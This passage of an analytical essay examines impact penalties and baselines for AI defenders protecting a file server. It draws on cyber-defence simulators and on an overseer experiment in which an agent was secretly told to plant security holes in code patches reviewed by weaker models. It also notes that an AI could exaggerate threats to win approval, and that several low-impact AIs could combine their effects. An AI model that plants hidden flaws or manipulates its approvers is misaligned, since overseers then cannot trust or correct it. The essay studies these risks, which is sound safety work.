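Both ends of this range are ratios of reward to deviation. A single weight can separate acts only by that ratio, so a weight that allows defence and deters the shortcut exists only if defence earns more reward per unit of deviation than the shortcut does.

For example, suppose the file is worth 2 per step and the shortcut gains 0.3 with a deviation of 0.05. The ratios are 4 for the defense and 6 for the shortcut, so no weight makes the defender save the file and leave the shortcut alone. At a weight of 3.9, it saves the file and takes the shortcut. At 5, it abandons the file but still takes the shortcut. Above 6, it neither saves the file nor takes the shortcut.

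Raising the reward for the file to 4 opens a range between 6 and 8. This is more precise than lowering the weight, because the penalty for the shortcut stays the same. But the larger reward also offsets the penalty for any damage done in saving the file. Lindner and colleagues object to large rewards for this reason.

Rewarding drastic defence also conflicts with a safeguard in Armstrong and Levinstein's design. They cap the task reward and want the AI to be able to get close to the cap easily, so that it can't justify a huge impact by a huge gain. Rewarding drastic defence means raising the cap for the acts with the largest effects. They also doubt that lowering the weight on the impact penalty always leads to a safe setting. Once an AI has visibly done anything, news of it might affect economic policy or AI development, so even a small useful act might count as a large impact.

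### Paying for outcomes on a simulated network

Operators don't have to list the acts they want if they can reward outcomes instead. Researchers in automated network defense already do this. In TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a public competition run by a defense research partnership of five English-speaking countries, five software agents protect the simulated network of a military drone base. Scripted users try to work while a scripted attacker spreads through the network. The defenders start at 0 points and can only lose points. The table gives the penalty per event, first for the opening phase and then for the phase in which mission A is active.

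| Zone | A user's work fails | A user can't reach a service | Attacker's impact or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| Contractor network | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Restricted zone A | 1 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
| Operational zone A | 1 / 10 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 10 |
| Restricted zone B | 1 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Operational zone B | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The defenders can restore a machine to a known good state, but this takes five steps, and nobody can work on the machine in the meantime. During mission A, the defenders lose 10 points for each failed piece of work in operational zone A, the same as for a successful attack there. The score therefore penalizes them for disrupting users as well as for failing to protect them.

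The penalties for failed work and unreachable services resemble a decrease-only side-effect penalty with a starting-state baseline. They compare the network with one that works, and they apply whether the attacker or the defender broke it. But the organizers chose which losses count, and they change the penalties and the permitted connections when the mission changes, which avoids the problem of an outdated snapshot. The penalty for the attacker's impact is also close to the starting-state baseline, because an idle defender incurs it. Unlike any standard side-effect penalty, however, it counts only what the attacker does.

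*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found another penalty, which the published tables leave out. The simulator deducts one point from the team for every order to restore a machine. This resembles the stepwise inaction baseline, since the defender is penalised once for acting and not at all for doing nothing. However, if an order reaches an agent still busy with an earlier action, the simulator ignores the order but still deducts the point. A stepwise penalty would be 0 for such an order, because the world is the same with or without it.

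The restore charge makes up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP and 27.3% of those lost by H-MARL Expert, two published defenders that other researchers use for comparison. It also accounts for 40.3 points of the 50.9-point difference between their losses. Even so, the charge is far too small to make defence worse than doing nothing. A defender that does nothing loses about 6,593 points per episode, while in the same runs KEEP lost about 187 and H-MARL Expert about 136.

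The restore charge also stays the same however bad the attack is. When Rice and colleagues used an attacker designed to do more damage, the two defenders' losses rose about sixfold, and the charge's share of those losses fell to 6.6% and 4.9%. An absolute inaction penalty, by contrast, increases with the amount of damage the defender prevents.

If designers added such a penalty to this score, a rough calculation shows that defending would still be worthwhile at any weight below 12.8. KEEP saves about 6,400 points over 500 steps compared with doing nothing, or 12.8 per step, and the deviation in relative reachability can never be more than 1.

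Other simulators penalise acting much more heavily. Yawning Titan, a simpler network simulator, gives a defender 0.5 for doing nothing and subtracts 1 for restoring a machine and 10 for isolating one. The defender also loses 1 per step for each compromised machine, but only once more than 30% of the network is compromised. Isolating a machine therefore raises the total reward only if it prevents more than ten of these 1-point losses, and there are none early in an attack. The bonus for doing nothing makes the reward resemble a stepwise inaction baseline especially closely. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) calls these values arbitrary and notes that nobody has clearly justified their sizes.

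They tested whether a defender needs such penalties. In a fast version of an earlier CAGE challenge, they trained some agents on the standard reward and others on a much simpler one, which was 1 for each step with no compromised machines and the attacker still confined to the users' part of the network, and 0 otherwise. With no penalty for restoring, the agents trained on the simple reward restored 66 machines per 100-step episode, compared with 86 for those trained on the standard reward. They also had slightly fewer compromised machines on average, 1.29 instead of 1.41.

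Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards can lead agents to use disruptive actions sparingly without a penalty for using them, but their other results make this less convincing. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents with a simple reward restored a machine at all 100 steps, while agents penalised for restoring did so about 81 times. In the worst 5% of episodes in the CAGE version, the simple reward also led to 3.11 compromised machines instead of 2.02.

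Designers can reward defence without listing the acts it requires, but they must list the outcomes and assign a value to each. This is feasible in a simulator, where the designers built everything that could break. On a real network, the list will miss some harms, and those are the harms a side-effect penalty was supposed to cover.

### A large effect from two small ones

Schimpf and Fluri's argument assumes that an AI would have to carry out the drastic defence. They acknowledge that people might protect themselves in other ways, for example by not developing such AI and banning further progress toward it. Armstrong and Levinstein's asteroid example suggests another possibility, in which no single AI takes drastic action.

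Each of the two AIs supplies one coordinate for the laser and considers only worlds where the other is off, even if it is almost certain that the other is on. Both are actually on, so the laser deflects the asteroid, and neither AI's penalty counts the result.

Operators could try this on the file server by requiring two keys, each held by a different program, to remove the attacker. If only one program supplies its key, the attacker stays and wipes the file, exactly as in the inaction baseline. Each program therefore receives a penalty of 0 for supplying its key, while a single defender would receive an absolute penalty of 0.5 per step for the same removal.

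The penalty then no longer restrains anything that needs both keys. If locking out an administrator also takes two keys, the programs can do that without penalty. Only their task rewards prevent it, just as the laser points at the asteroid rather than a city only because the two AIs are rewarded for the correct coordinates. The operators also have to know which drastic act they want before they can divide it up, so they again have to list acts in advance. This is harder against an intruder, who can change plans, than against an asteroid on a predictable path. The intruder could also stop the whole defense by disabling either program.

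Harmful effects can combine in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact that none of them has individually. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but say that this patches one problem and doesn't prove there are no others. Indifference helps when either AI alone would cause the harm, because neither can then discount its own impact on the grounds that the other would have caused the harm anyway. It doesn't help when the harm requires both AIs, as in the asteroid example.

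### Asking people first

With human approval, operators wouldn't have to foresee every drastic act, because they could judge each one when the defender proposed it. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a low-impact design that allows this, in which the penalty covers everything the AI does except the content of its messages. A defender could then recommend locking an account, and a person could decide whether to do it. This confines the danger to what the messages say, which could still be harmful.

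In reply to a comment on their post, Schimpf and Fluri also consider letting people approve high-impact acts. They think whether this works depends on how well people can understand the consequences of both the act and a baseline such as inaction. To judge a defensive act, people would need to know what the attacker would do next.

People can't review every action, so *low impact* suggests using the impact measure to choose which parts of a plan the operators review, starting with those that have the largest impact. The baseline then determines what they see. Under an absolute inaction penalty on the file server, holding and removing the attacker each have a deviation of 0.5, while wiping the file has a deviation of 0. The operators would therefore be asked to approve either way of saving the file, but not wiping it. Under a starting-state baseline, they would be asked about wiping the file,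 removing the attacker and doing nothing.

The article also warns that an AI may have a reason to influence what its programmers approve. If approval removes the penalty, a defender could benefit from exaggerating a threat.

Approval also takes time. Rice and colleagues write that intrusions spread between machines in minutes, and that companies already use automated rules to isolate or reinstall machines with no person involved. Bates and colleagues describe human response speed as a bottleneck that automated defence could remove. In CAGE Challenge 4, an attacker with a foothold on a machine needs two steps to gain full control and two more for a disruptive attack, while restoring the machine takes five. Even a defender that starts restoring immediately can be too late, and waiting for approval adds further delay.

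One compromise is to let the defender hold off the attacker without asking, and require approval only for permanent removal. This fits a decrease-only inaction penalty, which is zero for holding. Under the absolute version, the penalty for holding for $n$ steps while waiting for an answer is $0.5\beta n$, which is 120 units of reward when $n = 30$ and the weight $\beta$ is 8. If each hold works 99% of the time, the file has about a 74% chance of surviving 30 steps.

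Rice and colleagues' experiments also show that the timing of a supervisor's orders affects how well the defender performs. They added a script that could see every infected machine and ordered the defending agents to restore them. When the script sent its orders immediately, many reached busy agents and were lost. Only 60.5% took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL Expert. When the script waited until an agent was free, about 99% took effect. Against the more damaging attacker, waiting improved the scores by 173 and 316 points per episode, respectively.

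Against the standard attacker, H-MARL Expert scored about 24 points lower with the immediate orders than without a supervisor, mainly because the team was penalised for orders that never ran. In another test against the more damaging attacker, the script could decide while an agent was busy and keep the order until the agent was free. This made no detectable difference for KEEP compared with deciding only once the agent was free, but it lowered H-MARL Expert's score by about 30 points. An order that arrives a few steps late can therefore still be useful if the system doesn't lose it. However, these results are for a script with perfect information, and a human supervisor would have to work from alerts that are mostly noise.

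### Adjusting the penalty during use

Software can review actions much faster than people can. Overman and Bayati have a group of weaker AI models score each action that a stronger one proposes. If $q_i(s,a)$ is the score that overseer $i$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action, the penalty is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \bigl|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\bigr|.$$

This has the same form as AUP's penalty, with the overseers' scores in place of the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. The agent picks the action with the highest value of its own score minus $\lambda\Delta$. The weight $\lambda$ changes after every step:

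$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss at that step (between 0 and 1), $\alpha$ is the average loss the operators will accept, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. Harmful outcomes raise the weight and harmless ones lower it, so nobody has to choose the right weight in advance.

In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. The researchers gave it the most computing effort for one patch, and half the time secretly told it to put a security hole in that patch. The patch with the least effort was always honest and served as the baseline. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did the reviewing in ten calls, each covering a patch and four randomly chosen files from the project.

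| Method | Patches with a planted hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Accept a 5% rate of holes | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Accept a 25% rate of holes | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Ignore the overseers | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of holes at or below both targets, but at the 5% target the agent solved only about half as many problems as without oversight. In a text-based game with a 10% target for avoidable ethical violations, the rate was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without oversight, and the agent kept about nine-tenths of its reward.

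The only adversary in the patch experiment is the supervised agent, and the overseers are models rather than people. The mathematical guarantee allows an adversary to choose the situations the agent faces. Under this guarantee, the average loss after $t+1$ steps exceeds the target by at most a fixed amount divided by $t+1$. If reports of losses arrive up to $D$ steps late, the limit rises by only $D/(t+1)$. But the proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, so it doesn't cover doing nothing as the baseline on a server under attack, where inaction causes losses.

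Without that assumption, the method can fail completely. Suppose defending is worth 1 more per step than doing nothing and has a penalty of 0.5 before weighting, so the agent defends as long as the weight $\lambda$ is below 2. With the patch experiment's $\eta$ of 0.3 and a target of 0.05, each loss raises the weight by 0.285 and each step without a loss lowers it by 0.015. If the weight starts at 0 and the attacker succeeds eight times in a row, it reaches 2.28 and the defender stops defending. Every later step under attack is a loss, which raises the weight further, so the defender stays idle for as long as the attack lasts.

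Overman and Bayati also say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls an average over many steps. A defender that loses an irreplaceable database once in a thousand steps could easily meet its target.

The text-based games had no option to do nothing, so the researchers used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline and counted only avoidable violations as losses. A similar rule on the file server could make holding or removing the attacker the baseline, but it would need a reliable judgment of which available action does the least harm. In the games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made that judgment and was also the model playing.

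## Replacing inaction with another default

Overman and Bayati needed a baseline other than inaction because their games had no option to do nothing. A defender has a different reason to want one, since doing nothing on a server under attack means losing the file. But a new default is useful only if it lets the defender stop an attacker without also stopping everybody else. Replacing the diner in the sushi experiment with a thief changed nothing in the agent's calculation, which suggests a general argument that this takes more information than the usual penalties have:

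1. A diner and a thief who take the same dish off the belt can cause exactly the same physical change.
2. A penalty that depends only on states, transition probabilities and the agent's own abilities has the same value in any two cases that match in those respects.
3. The agent should leave the diner alone and stop the thief.

No such penalty can therefore guide the agent correctly in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the agent needs to know something about what people value, who has a right to the dish, or who has the authority to take it.

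The second premise is a matter of mathematics. Suppose $\phi$ matches each state of the diner's restaurant with one in the thief's, and the probabilities of moving between states are the same in both. Then every reachability is the same too, so

$$d_{RR}(\phi(s);\, \phi(s')) = d_{RR}(s;\, s').$$

Attainable utility behaves the same way if $\phi$ also translates the auxiliary goals. Randomly drawn goals might favor one case by chance, but not on average. The three common baselines also match, because the starting states and the effects of doing nothing correspond.

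The third premise is a moral judgment that few people would dispute. The agent could still act correctly if it had a task reward for catching thieves or a person approving its actions, but then the missing information would come from the reward or the person.

### When the consequences differ

The first premise is the easiest to dispute. In a more detailed model, the diner pays the bill, whereas a theft costs the owner money and may bring the police. A penalty with a long enough forecast could count these differences. This helps only if the wrongful act reliably removes more of the agent's options than the legitimate one, which it may not. On the server with many files and no backups, an administrator who deletes ten obsolete files raises the starting-state penalty from 0 to 0.999, while an attacker who deletes a single vital file raises it to 0.5, so the defender has more reason to stop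 the administrator.

Some consequences also make no difference to what the agent can achieve. Turner, commenting on Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), gave the example of a vase breaking on the other side of the planet. The restaurant owner's lost income might likewise not affect what a dish-carrying robot can do. An attacker can also deliberately remove the differences between an attack and legitimate use, for instance by using a stolen administrator account to delete a file exactly as an administrator would.

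The commenters disagreed about how much information a penalty needs about which effects are bad. Armstrong argued that it has to represent the fact that a pedestrian's death is bad, while a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the usual measures already separate the two cases, because hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than startling a pigeon. Koen Holtman then asked about an agent that must drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. Krakovna agreed that impact measures probably can't do without such information entirely, but thought an agent might learn it by observing how people have arranged the world. A server's access lists provide some evidence of this kind, since they record who may delete what, but an intruder who can edit them can also change what the defender learns from them.

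### A competent routine

For a car on a winding road, the obvious replacement for doing nothing is following the road. The formulas allow this. Krakovna and colleagues define their baseline policy as a default course of action and give doing nothing only as an example. If $\pi_0$ is the routine, the stepwise baseline becomes

$$s'_{t+1} = T_{\pi_0}(s_t).$$

In the three-state example of the car and the coffee, the baseline is now a car still on the road with a full cup. The decrease-only penalty for spilling the coffee rises from 0 to 1/3. The penalty is 2/3 for crashing and 0 for careful driving.

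On the file server, the routine could either hold off the live actor or remove it. The table gives the penalty for each first action. Where two figures appear, the first is the decrease-only penalty and the second is the absolute penalty.

| Default | Do nothing | Hold | Remove | Wipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.5 | 0 |
| Hold | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove | 0.25 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 / 0.5 |

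Under either new default, the defender can no longer wipe the file without penalty. In a world without chance, an agent that follows the routine matches the baseline exactly, so whoever writes the routine chooses the one course of action that the penalty never discourages. If the routine is "hold", the defender has the same reason to block an administrator as to block an intruder. A rule such as "hold off anyone without a valid work order" would distinguish the two, but only by using information about authority, as the argument implies.

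Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy they know to be safe, though they warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Designing such a policy is probably harder for a defender than for a car, because an adversary, unlike a road, changes in response to what the policy does.

People can also cheat through their choice of default. In the table, wiping the file has a penalty of 0.5 if the default is holding and none if the default is doing nothing, so anyone who could pick the default afterward could erase the penalty. Chen's pricing scheme prevents this with a contract that fixes in advance which safe action each proposed action and history is compared with, so the operator can't change the comparison after seeing the price.

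Penalties with rollouts need a second default for what the agent does in the forecast after its action. Lindner and colleagues object to using inaction here because an agent could then forecast a jump but not its landing. They propose a different rollout policy, such as the agent's current one. This would help a defender that takes a server offline to clean it, since the forecast would include putting it back online. But it would also undo the reduction in penalty that averaged rollouts gave temporary blocks. If the defender keeps holding in one forecast and does nothing in the other, each hold has the full absolute penalty of 0.5, as it does without rollouts.

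### A simpler policy, or the staff

In the same discussion of Vika's post, Turner suggested training the default instead of writing it by hand. The stepwise baseline would use a "dumber" policy that captures what should normally happen, and AUP would then amount to improving on that policy.

Suppose the simple policy blocks a given attack with probability $q$ and otherwise lets the attacker wipe the file. Averaging over the two outcomes gives these penalties:

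| First action | Decrease-only | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $q/2$ | $q/2$ |
| Hold | 0 | $(1-q)/2$ |
| Remove | $(1+q)/4$ | $1/2$ |
| Wipe | $q/2$ | $q/2$ |

Even under the absolute penalty, holding is penalized less than doing nothing once $q$ is above one half. But if the simple policy always misses a new kind of attack, $q$ is 0 and the penalties are the same as for plain inaction. The absolute penalty therefore encourages defense against attacks that a simple defender would probably stop, and discourages it against attacks for which the operators need a better defender. The people who choose the training examples also decide whether the simple policy blocks administrators.

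The default could also be what a human would do. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that judges performance against the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. The same comparison could measure impact. On the server, the default would be whatever the staff on duty would have done. If they would have blocked the intruder in time, doing nothing has a penalty of 0.5. If the attack comes while they are asleep, the file is lost in the baseline too, so doing nothing has no penalty.

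### What people expected

In an exchange with Krakovna about what makes an event feel impactful, Rohin Shah suggested comparing what the agent does with what people expected it to do. In his traffic example, the stepwise inaction baseline compares the other drivers with drivers who have just fallen into a coma. Those comas would cause crashes and a huge traffic jam, so every driver who keeps driving has an enormous impact on everyone else. If the comparison is with what people expected, normal driving has almost no impact, and a driver who does fall unconscious has a large one.

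Krakovna answered that the full inaction baseline compares a driver with one who never left the garage. Shah replied that a person's life, unlike a training episode, has no obvious starting point for such a baseline. The roads in that baseline would also always be empty, so other drivers would count as having an impact on anyone who wanted to drive at 120 miles an hour.

Using the staff's expectations as the baseline would separate the two cases on the server. If the staff expect the defender to block intruders and let administrators work, the baseline contains an intact file in the first case and a deleted one in the second. This works because the expectations already include a judgment about who may delete what. Krakovna objected that collecting expectations requires a lot of information from people, and that the expectations may not be well defined. Someone can be surprised by another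 person's behavior and also think they should have expected it. Shah agreed that there is no clear way to put the idea into code. He had offered it as an account of what people call impact, without claiming that penalizing impact would prevent catastrophes.

Staff who have watched a defender fail every week will come to expect failure, and further failures will then incur no penalty. An absolute penalty would also discourage an unexpected response to an attack, even if no other response were adequate.

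### Harm compared with a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare how well off a person is with how well off the same person would have been had the agent taken a default action. If $U$ measures the person's welfare, the expected harm is

$$h = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\bigl(U(\text{default}) - U(\text{actual}),\ 0\bigr)\bigr].$$

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, of whom half recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but the first harms nobody. Half of the patients killed by the second would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. An agent that maximizes $U - \lambda h$ for a positive $\lambda$ prefers the first treatment, while one that looks only at recovery rates is indifferent between them.

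The harm formula resembles a decrease-only penalty with a person's welfare in place of the agent's abilities. On the server, suppose the owner's welfare is 1 if the file is intact and 0 if an intruder destroys it. If the default is doing nothing, saving the file causes no harm, and the welfare term gives the defender a reason to save it. Wiping the file also causes no harm, since the owner would have lost it anyway, but the defender gains nothing by it. If the default is holding, doing nothing and wiping the file each cause a harm of 1. Removing the intruder causes no harm, although relative reachability penalizes it by 0.5 against the same default.

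If the live actor is an administrator deleting a file that the owner wants gone, the welfare figures swap, and blocking the deletion does a harm of 1 even with inaction as the default. So this measure can distinguish the diner from the thief without a new baseline, but somebody has to specify whose welfare counts and what it depends on. Richens and colleagues also assume a causal model of the situation, and a defender's model would have to include the attacker.

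They choose a default to suit the question, using a placebo to judge a medicine and standard clinical practice to judge negligence. A defender's operators would face a similar choice. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) treats the difference between harming people and failing to benefit them as a central problem, and makes it depend on a default level of welfare. A defender that lets the intruder through has harmed the file's owner if the default is an intact file, but has only failed to help if the default is a wiped one. According to the paper, reasonable people can disagree about the right default, as they do about euthanasia.

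An agent's own estimate of harm may also be wrong. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same kind of comparison to an AI's internal model and proves that observed behavior constrains how much harm the AI can believe a decision would do.

### Protecting other agents' goals

A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf loses nothing by relative reachability or AUP as long as it can still reach the tool itself, even if nobody else can. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, use this example to argue for counting other agents' abilities instead. In their method, a plan has a goal side effect on another agent if that agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but can't afterward. The designer lists pairs of goals and agents and gives each pair a weight. If $H$ is the list, the penalty is

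$$\sum_{(G,\,i)\in H} w(G,i)\cdot \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{agent } i \text{ can no longer achieve } G\bigr],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

One test used a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. A beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oil, so the direct route cuts them off from all three of their goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan chosen to minimize the penalty left only one goal out of reach. Planning took 38 seconds instead of half a second. A stricter version of the penalty also counts cases where an animal can still reach its goal but has to change its plan.

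Klassen and colleagues assume that the other agents wait until the first agent has finished, so their method would not account for an attack in progress. On the file server, the attacker acts during the defender's step. Suppose the owner's goal is to read the file, with weight $w_O$, and the attacker's goal is to have it wiped, with weight $w_A$.

| First action | Owner's goal | Attacker's goal | Penalty |
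|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Lost | Achieved | $w_O$ |
| Hold | Achievable | Achievable | 0 |
| Remove the attacker | Achievable | Lost | $w_A$ |
| Wipe the file | Lost | Achieved | $w_O$ |

With equal weights, permanently defeating the attacker is penalized as much as losing the file. The definition doesn't distinguish legitimate goals from illegitimate ones, so blocking an attacker's goals is penalized like blocking anyone else's. The problem gets worse if the weights are probabilities, as Klassen and colleagues suggest for a designer who is unsure which agent will act next and with what goal. An attacker who is 90% likely to act next would then have a weight of 0.9 and the owner at most 0.1, so the penalty for removing the attacker would be at least nine times the penalty for letting the attacker win.

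If the designer sets $w_A$ to 0, removal carries no penalty, but losing the file does. Giving an administrator's deletion a positive weight then penalizes locking out the administrator. Because the weights belong to pairs, the list can protect an employee's goal of reading a file but not the same employee's goal of destroying it. This gives the right answers for both the diner and the thief, but only if the defender can tell them apart. Klassen and colleagues warn that protecting the listed goals may block unlisted ones, and that someone could use the same technique to restrict others deliberately.

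Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning. The agent's reward includes what others are likely to earn, weighted by a "caring coefficient" for each of them. In one test, the shortest path to an exit crosses another agent's garden. With a coefficient of 0 for the gardener, the agent walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, which defends the gardener but forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

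In another test, two agents share the only key to a factory. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key but saves the second 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 makes it return the key. Likewise, a defender with a coefficient of just 0.02 for an intruder would give up 1 point to give the intruder 90. A coefficient of 0 makes the defender ignore the intruder's interests, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues caution that people could also set coefficients to make an agent work against others. They note too that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. If an attacker had a hundred times as much at stake as the owner, the defender would favor the attacker even if the attacker's coefficient were only slightly more than a hundredth of the owner's.

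Such conflicts can arise even when nobody is hostile. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated grid worlds in which an assistant helps one user while a bystander is present. Helping the user reduced the bystander's ability to influence events in 27% to 96% of these worlds, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and capabilities.

### What happens and what should happen

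Most of these alternatives build some idea of correct behavior into the comparison. In the comments on Vika's post, adamShimi observed that the default is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what should not, as when a car hits a pedestrian. The commenter asked whether an impact measure should therefore put a value on the baseline, so that the agent departs from bad defaults and preserves good ones.

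Krakovna replied that the baseline describes only what happens by default. It is meant to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen. When adamShimi said that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing someone by doing nothing, Krakovna suspected that the difference came partly from the word "killing".

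Krakovna's position is consistent, and it separates what the agent caused from what it ought to have prevented. For a defender, the task reward alone then has to account for the second. A default of routinely blocking intruders combines the two, as does Turner's trained policy, which is meant to capture what should normally happen. The people who train that policy would have to decide what that is.

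### Whether a penalty can do without values

A dispute about how much impact measures can achieve underlies these proposals. Shah thinks it is hard for a measure to be simultaneously objective (independent of human values), safe (preventing every catastrophic outcome) and useful (leaving the AI able to do what people want). Achieving any two is easier. For example, if a task is worth at most 1 and every action except doing nothing has a penalty of 2, the penalty is objective and safe but not useful, because the agent never does anything.

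To show that objectivity and safety can conflict too, Shah imagines that people cared most about AI not beating them at the board game Go. Building a program that won would then have been a catastrophe, despite its tiny physical effects. Naiff and Goel discuss the reverse case, in which an AI notices that its actions will slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass.

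Turner replied that Shah's objection seemed impossible to falsify, and that critics should first describe a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, which Turner had not yet seen anyone do. Turner also said that no one had named a goal AUP can't pursue in some low-impact way, and that ruling out certain methods is a different flaw from ruling out the goal.

The file server example somewhat weakens both replies. If the defender does nothing and the attacker destroys everything, the outcome is terrible and the defender's measured impact is 0. Turner could fairly answer that the attacker caused it, and that the measure is supposed to stop catastrophes caused by the AI. There may also be no low-impact way to save the file. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, a temporary block gets a small penalty, but if only permanent removal will save the file, the defender has no gentler option.

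Practical reasons also favor leaving values out of the penalty where possible. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that an agent can reliably learn from human oversight which side effects to avoid, because this depends on how varied the supervised situations are and how well the agent generalizes. They expect a built-in penalty to be more robust. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent should remove carbon dioxide from the air if it finds a free way to do so, and that a value-neutral penalty would discourage this.

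By 2020, Turner had narrowed the claim. In the discussion with Holtman, Turner wrote that impact measures have at least two purposes: to stop advanced AI from seizing power, and to prevent ordinary damage such as broken vases. Turner expected that the first would not require knowledge of what things mean to people, but that a complete solution to the second would.

Holtman doubted that even the first purpose could ignore other actors, because power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when parties with conflicting goals share an environment. Turner thought it should be enough for the AI not to gain much power for itself, though Turner was also beginning to study settings with several players. A defender restrained in that way would be less dangerous to its operators, but if two people were each deleting a file, it would still need other information to decide which of them to stop.
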